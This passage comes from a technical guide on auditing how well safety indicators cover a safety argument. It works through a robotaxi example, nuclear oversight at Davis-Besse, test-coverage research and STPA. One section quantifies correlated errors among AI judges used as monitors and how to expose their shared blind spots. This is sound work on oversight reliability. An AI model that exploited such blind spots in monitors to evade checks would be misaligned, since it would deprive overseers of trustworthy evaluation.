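This measures how much independent information several judges give about the same item, whereas the effective number of metrics measures how weight is distributed across different elements. At this correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be matters of interpretation. But on items where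 at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ,

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two judges with error rates of 10% and 5% have a joint error rate of 0.5% if their errors are independent, and up to 5% if the worse judge also makes every mistake the better one makes. For two judges with 5% error rates and the correlation that Kohli measured, the joint error rate is about 2.1%. The second judge would then remove a little over half of the undetected errors, while a developer who assumed independence might have expected 95%.

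Choosing judges from different model families may help only a little. Across 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 within a family, but their joint error was only slightly lower, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another type, joint error was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). A developer would usually gain more from a more accurate judge than from adding one from another family. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%.

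### Remedies and their costs

Testing the metric itself is often the easiest remedy. The robotaxi's engineers could take recorded drives, delete the same pedestrians from the camera's and the lidar's detections, and check whether M1 rises. It would not, so in an afternoon they would learn that they cannot use M1 to monitor A7.

Repeated tests also limit how long a metric stays blind after a fault. If the fault occurs at a random moment, the metric is blind for half the test interval on average, plus the repair time. The NRC uses the same formula to estimate how long a component was out of action when the exact time of failure is unknown. If a metric goes blind once every five years and takes five days to repair, it would be blind about 10% of the time with yearly tests and about 1% with monthly tests.

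The company needs another source of data for A7, because testing more often would not make M1 suitable for it. It could place thermal cameras at a few junctions and compare their recordings with what passing robotaxis detected. If the car misses 1 pedestrian in 200, a sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one that both sensors missed. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 6%. Each comparison would take ten hours at one minute per pedestrian, and the company would also have to pay for the cameras and get the city's permission. It would have to repeat the comparison at night and in fog, when shared misses are most likely. Reviewing the car's own video would cost less, but a person who cannot see the pedestrian in a dark image would make the same mistake as the detector.

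If this fifth metric replaced M1 for A7, the effective number would rise from 1.5 to about 2.4, and the watched weight would actually be 50.

For the records that depend on mechanics, an inspector from another department could compare 20 cars with their paperwork every quarter, which would check M2 and M4 together. At an hour per car, this would take 80 hours a year. For AI judges, people can label a random sample of transcripts, including ones that every judge passed. This is slow and expensive, and finding rare problems requires large samples.

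Gorbett and colleagues offer an easier but partial check, which is to ask each judge about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so the check works without knowing the right answer. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, it exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their text answers, depending on the dataset. It cannot expose judges that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

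Every extra metric also brings false alarms and needs maintenance, so an auditor should not object every time assumptions share a metric. The robotaxi's maintenance records serve two elements with a combined weight of only 6, and a quarterly inspection would soon reveal any gaps in them. The mobile link carries far more weight, but sharing it is acceptable if an alarm sounds whenever a car stops sending data. The company should insist on a separate source when one metric watches both a safeguard and its backup, or when, as with M1 and A7, the metric works only while the assumption it checks is true.

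## Why the percentage of monitored assumptions misleads

Managers and regulators may want a coverage audit summarised as a single figure, and the easiest to produce is the share of elements that have a metric. Seven of the robotaxi's ten elements have one, so the company could report coverage of 70%. Those seven account for only 50% of the weight, because the company has no metric for pedestrian behaviour (A8, weight 30), the answering time of remote staff (A9, weight 15) or fault reporting at the depots (A10, weight 5).

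### How the list of elements changes the score

The percentage depends on how finely the auditor splits the argument. The software check (M3) uses one version number for all the software in the car. If the auditor replaced the single row for approved software (A4) with a row for each of 11 software modules, the matrix would gain ten rows, all with a metric. The percentage would rise to 85% without any change in the monitoring or the risk. Merging rows can also lower the percentage.

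| List of elements | Rows with a metric | Weight with a metric |
|---|---|---|
| The ten original elements | 7 of 10 (70%) | 50% |
| Approved software split into 11 modules | 17 of 20 (85%) | 50% |
| A3 to A6 merged into "the vehicle is in order" | 4 of 7 (57%) | 50% |
| A1 to A6 only | 6 of 6 (100%) | 100% |

The last line shows what the company could have reported if the auditor had stopped early. The auditor found A7 to A10 by asking what else had to be true for the argument to hold. Three of the four have no metric, so adding them to the list lowered the score from 100% to 70%. A company that rewards its staff for a high score therefore gives them a reason not to look for unstated assumptions. Weighting the rows doesn't help, because an element missing from the list has no weight. An independent hazard analysis can give some idea of how many elements are missing.

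Counting only the nodes labelled as assumptions can make the percentage meaningless. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider has only one such node, so its percentage would be either 0% or 100%.

### Why rows with a metric are not equally well monitored

Approved software (A4), the detector's performance (A1) and sensor independence (A7) each add ten points to the percentage, but only A4 has a direct metric. A1 has an indirect one, the rate of sensor disagreements (M1), which cannot monitor A7 at all. Without A7, coverage falls to 60% of the rows and 40% of the weight, and only 10 of those 40 units of weight have a direct metric.

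The auditor could give indirect metrics half credit, which would lower the 40% to 25%. But that half would be a guess until somebody tests M1, which might catch most failures of A1 or very few.

Counting all elements equally also gives the company no reason to close the most important gap first. A new metric would raise the score from 70% to 80% whichever of the three unmonitored elements it covered. The share of the total weight covered by metrics would rise from 50% to 55% if the new metric covered fault reporting, but to 80% if it covered pedestrian behaviour.

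### How far to trust a weighted score

Weighted coverage is the weight of the elements that have a metric, divided by the total weight of all elements. It removes the effect of splitting an element into several rows, as long as the auditor divides the element's weight among them, but it is only as reliable as the weights.

The engineers' estimate for A8 matters most because it is the largest. If its true weight is *k* times their estimate and the others are right, then

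weighted coverage = 50 / (70 + 30*k*)

| True weight of A8 | Share of total after rescaling | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the estimate | 4% | 68% |
| Half | 18% | 59% |
| As estimated | 30% | 50% |
| Double | 46% | 38% |
| Ten times | 81% | 14% |

If this one estimate is off by up to a factor of two, the result could be anywhere from 38% to 59%. Doubling the weight of a minor element such as A3 would move the result only from 50% to 51%, so the auditor needs to test only the few largest estimates. The order of the gaps is more stable than the percentage, since no unmonitored element overtakes A8 in either case.

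Graydon and Holloway observed that people who propose confidence scores for safety arguments seldom test them in controlled experiments or against historical records, and usually offer an example in which the calculation gives a plausible result. The robotaxi is also such an example, so it can show how weighted coverage behaves but not whether companies that use it have fewer accidents.

### Evidence from software testing

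Software developers have long used a similar percentage called test coverage, which is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. Researchers have measured how well it predicts whether the tests find faults.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They built 31,000 test suites by drawing at random from the developers' tests, with 1,000 suites of each size, from three tests up to 3,000 in the largest cases. A tool then generated altered versions of each program, called mutants, with small changes such as a negated condition or a removed call. The researchers measured a suite's effectiveness as the share of mutants that made at least one of its tests fail.

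Test suites with higher coverage generally detected more mutants. The rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means both measures put the suites in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. But larger suites tend to have higher coverage simply because they contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. It fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero for Joda Time, a library for handling dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents.

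Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated the share of mutants that each suite detected in the code it ran. In HSQLDB, a database system, this share tended to be lower in suites with higher coverage (a correlation of −0.35), because some tests ran a lot of code and checked little of it. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) summarises Zhang and Mesbah's finding that effectiveness was strongly correlated with the number of assertions, the statements that check a result. A test that runs code without checking the result is like a metric that relates to an assumption but would hardly change if the assumption became false.

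Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this kind of study with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*. They argue that comparing random suites of equal size is unrealistic, because developers do not aim for a certain number of tests and can split one test into many without changing what it checks. They add that size and coverage rise together, so holding size constant necessarily weakens the correlation. In their experiment with 231 real faults, tests chosen to increase coverage found faults more often than the same number of random tests. But when they reduced a suite that detected a fault to a smaller one with full coverage, the smaller suite often missed the fault. Coverage was therefore a reasonable guide to which test to add next, but two suites with the same percentage could differ greatly in the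 faults they found.

The closest parallel to splitting rows comes from avionics. Certification of the most critical aircraft software requires a strict form of test coverage called MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a logical expression can change the outcome by itself. In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) wrote four real avionics systems in two equivalent versions, one with complex expressions and one that broke them into simple steps. Tests that satisfied MC/DC on the simple version reached only 13% to 68% coverage on the complex one, and found 18% to 99% fewer faults there than tests written for the complex version.

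In an example adapted from Gay and colleagues, a program should release a brake only if two sensors both report a clear road and the driver has pressed a button, but the programmer has written "or" between the sensors instead of "and". If the program combines the sensor readings in a separate step, tests can fully cover that step without the button pressed. The brake then stays engaged with either word, so the tests miss the mistake. If the program checks all three conditions in a single expression, full coverage requires tests with the button pressed, which expose the mistake. Gay and colleagues recommend measuring coverage on the version with the complex expression, since developers can save money by simplifying the code until it meets the coverage requirement.

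Test coverage can mislead when the tests are based on faulty code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, those whose tests covered more branches also found more of the bugs (a correlation of 0.86). Among suites from a single model, correlations were typically below 0.2. When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage was a poor guide to bug detection in every comparison. In one case, the code wrongly treated identical texts as different because the program stored them in different formats, and the model wrote a test requiring that wrong answer.

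A company that derives its metrics from its own safety argument runs a similar risk. If the argument assumes that pedestrians use crossings, an engineer might measure how well the car predicts pedestrians' movements at crossings. The assumption would count as monitored, but the metric would leave out everyone who crosses elsewhere.

The comparison with software makes the percentage look better than it is. Test coverage is measured against all of a program's code, whereas a list of assumptions may lack the most important one. Researchers can also plant thousands of faults in a program and count how many the tests detect, but to test a set of indicators this way they would have to make assumptions false in a working fleet or a very realistic simulator. However, safety arguments are much shorter than large programs. An auditor can read all 322 candidate rows for the collider, while nobody could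 inspect 724,000 lines of code one by one, so the auditor has less need of a summary figure.

### When the percentage is useful

The percentage takes almost no work to calculate once the matrix exists, while weights take far longer to estimate. If the list of elements stays the same, a manager can also use the percentage to track changes over time. If it fell from 70% to 60%, the manager would know that an element had lost its metric, perhaps because a workshop had stopped sending change reports.

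Aurora, a self-driving truck company, has published a percentage for its safety case over several years. Its *Second Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023) describes the figure as "a weighted measure of completeness across all claims" for the route between Dallas and Houston. The figure measures how much of the work on the argument Aurora has finished, not monitoring or a share of the risk. It reached 65% at the end of June 2023, up 21 points in three months, and the company expected to finish that year. The *4Q24 Shareholder Letter* puts it at 97% at the end of October 2024 and 99% three months later. The *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that it reached 100% in April 2025 and that regular driverless trips began on 27 April.

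Investors could see real progress in these figures, but not how long the rest would take. At the pace of spring 2023, the remaining 35 points would have taken five months, but they took about 22. The final 100% also applied only to one route, in daylight and clear weather.

A score of zero for one part of the argument is more informative than any overall percentage. The robotaxi company scores zero on the three elements that depend on what people do. That score would stay at zero if the elements were split into 30 rows or given different weights. Inozemtseva and Holmes similarly recommend using test coverage to find neglected parts of a program, and advise against setting it as a target.

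### What to report with the percentage

A company can correct most of the false impressions with a few more lines. The robotaxi company's report might look like this, with A7 counted as unmonitored:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Elements with a metric | 6 of 10 |
| Kind of observation | Continuous: 1 direct, 2 indirect. Event reports: 1 direct. Periodic records: 2 direct. None: 4 |
| Weighted coverage | 40%, or 31% to 47% if the weight of A8 is wrong by a factor of two |
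| Heaviest unmonitored elements | A8 pedestrian behaviour (30), A9 answering time (15), A7 sensor independence (10) |
| Concentration | M1 carries 30 of the 40 monitored units; effective number of metrics 1.7 |
| Element list | Version of 1 December 2026; separate rows only where parts can become false separately and need different observations |

The heaviest unmonitored elements should be the most prominent, because a manager can act on "nobody checks whether pedestrians behave as modelled" but not on "40% coverage". For a large safety case, the company could list the ten heaviest and give the score for each main branch of the argument.

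The date and the splitting rule let a reader judge whether two scores are comparable. Scores from two companies are rarely comparable unless the same auditor split both arguments by the same rule. If the list changes between reports, the company should give its current score on both the old and new lists. After splitting the software into 11 modules, for example, it would report 16 of 20 on the new list and still 6 of 10 on the old one.

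## What to do with assumptions that no metric covers

The robotaxi company has no working metric for four of its ten elements. Thermal cameras at a few junctions could cover sensor independence (A7). That leaves pedestrian behaviour (A8, weight 30), the time remote staff take to answer (A9, weight 15) and fault reporting at the depots (A10, weight 5). The company could build a metric for each of these, check them in other ways, or change the car or its use so that they matter less.

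### Seven options

| Option | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build a metric | Someone can name a reading that would contradict the element, and the data are affordable | The metric may be blind |
| Inspect periodically | A person can see the problem, and it takes longer to cause harm than the time between visits | Inspectors may see the problem and misjudge it |
| Repeat a test | The original evidence came from a test, and conditions may have changed since | The test may leave out whatever has changed |
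| Rely on event reports | The failure is a distinct event, and whoever notices it has a reason to report it | No reports can mean no failures or no reporting |
| Limit the system's use | The element matters mainly in certain places or conditions | The operator loses business and has to enforce the limit |
| Redesign the system | The element is critical and the other options are too slow or too weak | The new design brings new assumptions |
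| Accept the gap | The added risk is small, or another option is on its way | A temporary gap can become permanent |

The first four options improve coverage. Limiting use and redesigning reduce the element's weight. Accepting the gap does neither, so the auditor should keep counting an accepted row as unmonitored. Companies often need two options at once, because a good metric can take months to build and the system keeps running in the meantime.

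### Indicators and inspection in US nuclear plants

The NRC combines metrics with inspection at every commercial power reactor in the United States. Its Reactor Oversight Process began in April 2000 and replaced periodic ratings that critics considered inconsistent and highly subjective. *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (Travers, 1999) presented the new design to the Commission. The design divides safety into seven cornerstones.

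| Cornerstone | Aim |
|---|---|
| Initiating events | Prevent events that would put safety systems to the test |
| Mitigating systems | Keep safety systems able to respond to an accident |
| Barrier integrity | Keep the fuel cladding, coolant system and containment sound |
| Emergency preparedness | Be ready to respond to an emergency |
| Occupational radiation safety | Limit workers' exposure |
| Public radiation safety | Prevent harmful releases |
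| Physical protection | Keep out saboteurs and intruders |

Plant operators calculate the performance indicators and send them to NRC staff every quarter. Thresholds divide each indicator into four bands, from Green through White and Yellow to Red. A reading outside Green leads to extra inspection. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the old system rated each reactor only about once every two years.

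To plan the inspections, NRC staff broke each cornerstone into the activities and systems that support it. They wrote a procedure for each area, with its scope, methods and expected hours, and used risk estimates to decide how often and how closely to inspect it. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) describes this method. Inspectors watch emergency drills, for example, and examine the parts that keep radioactive material contained. The NRC (1999) also had them check the operators' indicator data.

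Three topics cut across all the cornerstones: human performance, whether workers feel able to raise safety concerns, and how well the plant finds and fixes its own problems. Everything else depends on these organisational assumptions, and the NRC relies mainly on inspectors to judge them.

In practice, regulators rely heavily on inspections. King reports that from 2015 to 2024, the only indicators to leave Green at any plant concerned transients, which are abrupt changes in a reactor's operation. The others may have stayed Green because the plants performed well, because the thresholds are insensitive, or both. NRC staff recently planned to expand the set of indicators and then decide which inspections were still necessary, which is roughly the order a coverage audit follows. They dropped the plan after the industry argued that the agency already had access to the plant data it needed.

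### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the steel head of the reactor vessel, when it tipped sideways. Beside it they found a cavity where acid had eaten through 6.63 inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick that was not designed to withstand the reactor's pressure. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had then also failed, the core would probably have melted.

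The acid came from the cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. Water leaking through a cracked nozzle turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. The industry had analysed this danger in 1993 and concluded that staff looking for acid deposits would find a leak well before the corrosion became dangerous. The NRC agreed but encouraged operators to develop more sensitive leak detection in case the analysis was wrong. They never installed it. The safety of the vessel head therefore depended on the assumption that visual inspections would find leaks in time, and the NRC did not verify that operators were inspecting effectively.

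One indicator measured leaks from the coolant system, and it stayed Green from the start of the Reactor Oversight Process until the discovery of the damaged reactor vessel head, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. The threshold for leaks of unknown origin was 0.5 gallons per minute, and the plant was losing between 0.1 and 0.3. The rate had reached 0.8 before the process began, which would have put the indicator in the White band and triggered an extra inspection. But that peak came mainly from a change to the piping of some relief valves, so inspectors might have been satisfied once the plant reversed the change.

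A lower threshold might have helped at Davis-Besse, where the normal leak rate was below 0.1. But it would not have been dependable, because tests had shown that acid could remove about 4 inches of steel a year at leak rates too small for the plants' instruments to measure.

There were many other signs. Between November 1998 and February 2002, staff had to clean acid off the air coolers in the containment building 28 times. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but at times staff had to change them daily, and from 1999 the filters were collecting rust. Workers found acid on the vessel head during the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000. In 2000 they estimated that 15 gallons of deposits had leaked out, and the deposits' red-brown colour indicated corroding steel.

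NRC inspectors knew about most of this, but nobody connected the information. Inspectors discussed the leakage in five consecutive reports in 1999. In 2000 the senior resident inspector, who worked at the plant full time, learned of the deposits but did not consider them significant, follow them up or tell a supervisor. In 2001 a team reviewing how the plant handled problems chose its cases from a list of one-line summaries. The summary for the deposits did not include their colour or quantity, and the team did not choose it.

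The NRC had an optional procedure for inspecting how plants controlled boric acid, but inspectors used it at only 15 reactor units in ten years. The agency cancelled it for lack of use in September 2001, less than six months before workers found the cavity. GAO adds that the NRC regarded the operator, FirstEnergy, as a good performer and therefore inspected the plant less.

### What the NRC changed

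The plant stayed shut for two years. NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that the task force made 51 recommendations and that senior managers endorsed all but two. The agency required more thorough examinations of vessel heads, trained inspectors to recognise boric acid damage and revised its guidance on following up problems. In 2004 GAO found that more than half of the planned actions were unfinished, and that the NRC still had no better way to detect early signs of declining safety.

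On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Under the staff's proposal, the yearly total for a typical site falls from 2,018 hours to 1,245. The boric acid review gets less time, and the separate procedure for verifying indicator data ends, and its main checks move into other inspections.

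King justifies the cuts with evidence that the plants have become safer. Events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60% in 25 years, and emergency shutdowns by about half. This is a good reason to inspect less where problems quickly become visible, but a weaker one where damage can stay hidden for years, as it did at Davis-Besse. That plant's good record had led to fewer inspections. King acknowledges that the new programme may miss some hidden problems and be slower to detect early signs of decline. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many reforms. The agency plans to complete its review of the inspection changes in December 2028.

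### Is inspection too infrequent and too subjective?

NRC inspectors worked close to the Davis-Besse vessel head often enough to find the corrosion, which probably started around 1996. They were there in both 1998 and 2000. Infrequent inspection can still be a problem. The refuelling shutdowns were two years apart, and at 4 inches a year, acid would get through the head in about 20 months. A leak that began in the first four months after a restart could therefore have gone through before anyone next looked.

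The objection about subjectivity is stronger. The inspectors at Davis-Besse had the evidence and misjudged it. King also describes large differences between the NRC's regional offices in how many minor findings they recorded. The gap was widest in 2013. Training narrowed it, but the effect fades as inspectors leave.

The NRC's 2026 remedy is to record a finding only if a problem has had an actual impact, such as disabling safety equipment. Inspectors will probably agree more often. However, a loss of safety margin that leaves the equipment working will now count as minor, so acid on a vessel head might not qualify as a finding until someone finds damage underneath. The operator must still correct minor problems, but fewer early warnings will appear in public reports.

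Defenders of inspection can reply that some assumptions have no good metric, particularly those about how an organisation behaves. No single number would have captured the tolerance of unsolved problems at Davis-Besse, for example. Managers repeatedly restarted the reactor with known leaks. In 2000, staff removed the equipment for cleaning the vessel head after one day, partly to keep to the schedule, although there was still acid on the head. The plant's own auditors then praised the cleaning as thorough without having looked at the head or the videos of it.

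Some of its effects could still be counted, such as leaks that a plant has found but not repaired, and the task force recommended studying an indicator for their number, size and duration. Inspectors did no better at judging the organisation directly. In February 2001 they reported favourably on whether staff felt free to raise safety concerns, but the task force later found weaknesses in the plant's system for handling those concerns.

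The lack of a metric is a good reason to inspect, but it doesn't show that the inspection works. An auditor should ask for the same details as for a metric: what the inspector will look at, what would count against the assumption, how often they will look, and who has to act on the result. The auditor should reject "Check the vessel head" but accept "Remove all deposits, photograph the bare steel, and keep the reactor shut down until an engineer has explained any red-brown residue."

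### Accepting a gap on the record

The NRC knowingly accepted a gap at Davis-Besse shortly before the discovery. After workers at another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the agency asked operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002 to inspect Davis-Besse. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then let it run until 16 February on the condition that the company took extra precautions.

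The agreement had a firm end date, and the shutdown led directly to the discovery of the cavity. The reasoning behind the agreement was much worse. GAO found that the NRC had used guidance meant for a different kind of decision and gave no rationale for more than a year. The NRC's risk estimate was too low, but it still exceeded the level the agency generally accepts. Because so little was in writing, GAO could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable.

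A usable record includes the unmonitored element, the reason it is unmonitored, how much risk this could add, and what protects people in the meantime. It also includes the name of one responsible person and a review date. It should specify what happens if that date passes without a decision, since otherwise the easiest course is to leave the element unmonitored.

### The robotaxi's three rows

For answering time (A9), the company should build a metric from the waiting times in its call software. The trigger should be the share of calls that take longer than 20 seconds to answer, because an average would hide the slow answers. If 950 callers wait 7 seconds and 50 wait a minute, the average is under 10 seconds, although one call in 20 breaks the assumption. A later redesign could let a stranded car pull over by itself, so a slow answer would matter less.

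Periodic inspection suits the fault-reporting assumption (A10) better than counting reports does. Every quarter, mechanics could examine cars that depot operators have just checked and look for unreported faults. If a tenth of faults go unreported, a sample of 30 faults has a 96% chance of including at least one unreported fault. The assumption has a weight of only 5, so the company can accept the gap between inspections.

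The row for pedestrian behaviour (A8) has the highest weight and needs several options together. Engineers can use the car's recordings to count how often pedestrians leave the area where the software expected them to be, but this metric covers only the pedestrians the car detected. Before entering a new city, the company should also repeat its original test of the prediction software with recordings from that city.

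Suppose the metric will take six months. Until then, the company can limit its cars to 30 km/h on streets where people often cross between vehicles. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only 10 metres from 30 km/h, so a wrong prediction is less likely to end in a collision. The remaining gap goes on record:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
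| Element | A8. Pedestrians behave as modelled |
| Reason for the gap | Software to compare predicted and actual paths is not ready |
| Criticality | 30 of 100 before the speed limit; engineers will estimate the reduction by 15 January 2027 |
| Interim protection | 30 km/h on listed streets, with a weekly check of recorded speeds |
| Owner | Head of the prediction team, by name |
| Review date | 1 June 2027 |
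| Earlier review if | The company enters a new city, or a car has a near miss after misjudging a pedestrian's path |
| If the date passes without a decision | Cars stop serving the listed streets |

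## Comparing the indicator set with an independent hazard analysis

All ten of the robotaxi company's elements come from its safety argument or from questions about it. If the company's engineers never thought of some way the car could hurt a pedestrian, the argument has no claim about it, so the matrix has no row for it. Searching the argument for unstated assumptions cannot fill this gap, because the auditor can question only the written reasoning steps.

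To look for what the argument omits, a separate team can start from the car and its surroundings and list the ways harm could occur. The auditor then compares this list with the company's.

### The cross-check

1. The auditor saves dated copies of the argument, the matrix and the indicator list, so that nobody can adjust them during the comparison.
2. The second team receives the design documents and operating procedures, and can talk to staff and ride in the cars. It does not see the argument, the company's own hazard analysis or the indicators.
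3. For each hazard, the team writes down the possible causes, what has to be true for the safeguards to work, and the earliest warning sign that someone could observe.
4. A person who worked on neither list matches the entries.
5. The same person puts each mismatch into one of four classes and records the reason. Both teams can object.

| Class | Robotaxi example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the argument | The argument has no claim about how quickly the car brakes after detecting a pedestrian | Add a row, then look for a metric |
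| Gap in the indicators | The second team lists pedestrians stepping out unexpectedly, which A8 covers but no metric does | Build a metric or choose another option |
| Error in the hazard analysis | The second team thinks remote staff can steer the car, but they can only talk to passengers | Correct the second list |
| Difference in wording | "Slow operator response" and "Remote staff answer within 20 seconds" | Treat as one entry |

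A mismatch can also reveal an error in the hazard analysis. If only the company's list includes camera drift, the second team has probably overlooked it.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes a real comparison of this kind. Two contractors competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle each drew up a list of hazards, and independent safety auditors matched the lists. One contractor's entry, "Human error", corresponded to three of the other's: a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals. Each contractor also listed a hazard that the other did not, excessive vibration in one case and inadequate ventilation in the other.

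Differences in wording need the most care, because auditors who attribute a mismatch to wording no longer count it as a gap. The auditors matched "Exposure to excessive noise" with "High audible noise level", but the second phrase could also refer to the risk of an enemy hearing the vehicle. A useful test is whether the same observation would reveal both problems. A sound meter in the cab would show that the crew was exposed to too much noise, but not how far the sound carried, so an indicator audit should list the two problems separately.

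Matched entries can still differ on severity. The contractors gave different ratings to 12 of the 35 hazards that both had found by the end. For two of these, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials, but a company that ranks its assumptions by consequence would want to know about them.

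### Deriving the second list with STPA

The second team can use any systematic method. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), from Leveson's group, is a good choice because it covers software, staff and management as well as components. Indicators can also be derived directly from the analysis, as Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in chapter 6 of the *STPA Handbook*. The table traces one of the robotaxi's unsafe control actions from the loss it could cause to an indicator.

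| Stage | What the team records | Robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Harm that the people responsible will not accept | A pedestrian dies or suffers an injury |
| Hazard | A condition that leads to a loss if circumstances are bad enough | The car is heading for a pedestrian and cannot stop in time |
| Control structure | Who or what gives commands, and what feedback they receive | The driving computer commands the brakes, using data from the camera and lidar |
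| Unsafe control action | A command that causes a hazard because it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or too short or long | The computer commands braking too late when a pedestrian is crossing ahead |
| Causal scenario | How this could come about | On a crowded street, the computer has to track so many people that it falls behind |
| Assumption | What has to be true to prevent the scenario | The brake command follows within half a second of the pedestrian coming into view |
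| Indicator | How someone would notice that the assumption was false | The share of brake commands for pedestrians that take longer than half a second |

If the delay doubled to one second, the car's stopping distance from 50 km/h would grow from 23 to 30 metres, and the car would hit a pedestrian 23 metres ahead at about 33 km/h. None of the company's four metrics would change. The camera and lidar would still agree about the pedestrian, the car would be running approved software, and the workshop would have nothing to report. None of the ten elements covers the delay either, since A1 concerns pedestrians the detector misses, not those it reports late. The mismatch is therefore a gap in the argument, which needs an eleventh row.

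For each indicator, Leveson and Thomas ask for a record of the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it proves false. The robotaxi company could calculate the delays from the cars' logs every night. If more than 1 in 1,000 exceeded half a second, it would lower the cars' speed limit on crowded streets until engineers had found the cause. Each delay should be measured from when the pedestrian becomes visible, because measuring from when the detector reports the pedestrian would leave out any delay in detection. Engineers would have to replay a sample of recordings to find when the pedestrian became visible.

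Numbers in a design are a good place to look for assumptions. TCAS, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision, has to work when two aircraft approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. Leveson and Thomas trace this figure to the assumption that no commercial aircraft flies faster than 600 knots. TCAS also has to work in traffic as dense as 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, because its designers expected traffic to reach that density by 1990 and not exceed it for 20 years. Both assumptions need checking as aircraft and traffic change.

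The control structure also reveals assumptions about people. If TCAS and an air traffic controller give conflicting instructions, the pilot is supposed to follow TCAS. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after their crews received conflicting instructions. The airline involved had not been training its pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict, and the control centre had for some time kept fewer controllers on duty at night than the designers assumed. Nobody was effectively checking the training, although the airline's training records could have revealed the problem before the accident.

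Starting with hazards also helps a company decide which data to collect. *A Systems Engineering Approach to Safety Performance Indicators and Accident Causality* (Thomas and Malmquist) reports that before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA was gathering 600 metrics a month, none of which helped to predict the accident. In the paper's own example, a pilot raises the aircraft's nose at low airspeed, wrongly believing that the automatic throttle is maintaining the speed. One safeguard works only if the crew switches off both pilots' flight directors (guidance displays) at the same time, so the indicator compares the two settings in recorded flight data. The indicator would still need a threshold to meet the UL 4600 definition.

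STPA can also miss causes. If the team leaves the depot operators out of the control structure, it will not examine what happens when they fail to report a fault. Leveson criticises indicators based on older methods because they cover only the causes those methods consider, and an incomplete control structure limits STPA in the same way.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, proposes the same cross-check as a way for AI developers to assess the coverage of their safety cases, because their published safety frameworks describe no systematic method for finding hazards.

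### How far two methods overlap

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each component could fail and trace the effects up to the whole system. STPA works in the opposite direction, starting from the losses, and can find dangerous situations in which every component works as designed.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and many more. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) got a different result in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, where they applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of an impending collision and then brakes. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, and they count 13 as common to both, which leaves 30 distinct hazards. FMEA missed several cases of the car braking unnecessarily, while STPA missed poor operating system performance and an attacker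 posing as a sensor.

The overlap depends on how finely each method splits the hazards. In Sulaman and colleagues' mapping, two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so the 13 common FMEA hazards match only 11 from STPA. That leaves 11 of the 22 STPA hazards unmatched, rather than the nine found by subtracting 13 from 22. An auditor should convert both lists to the same level of detail before counting matches.

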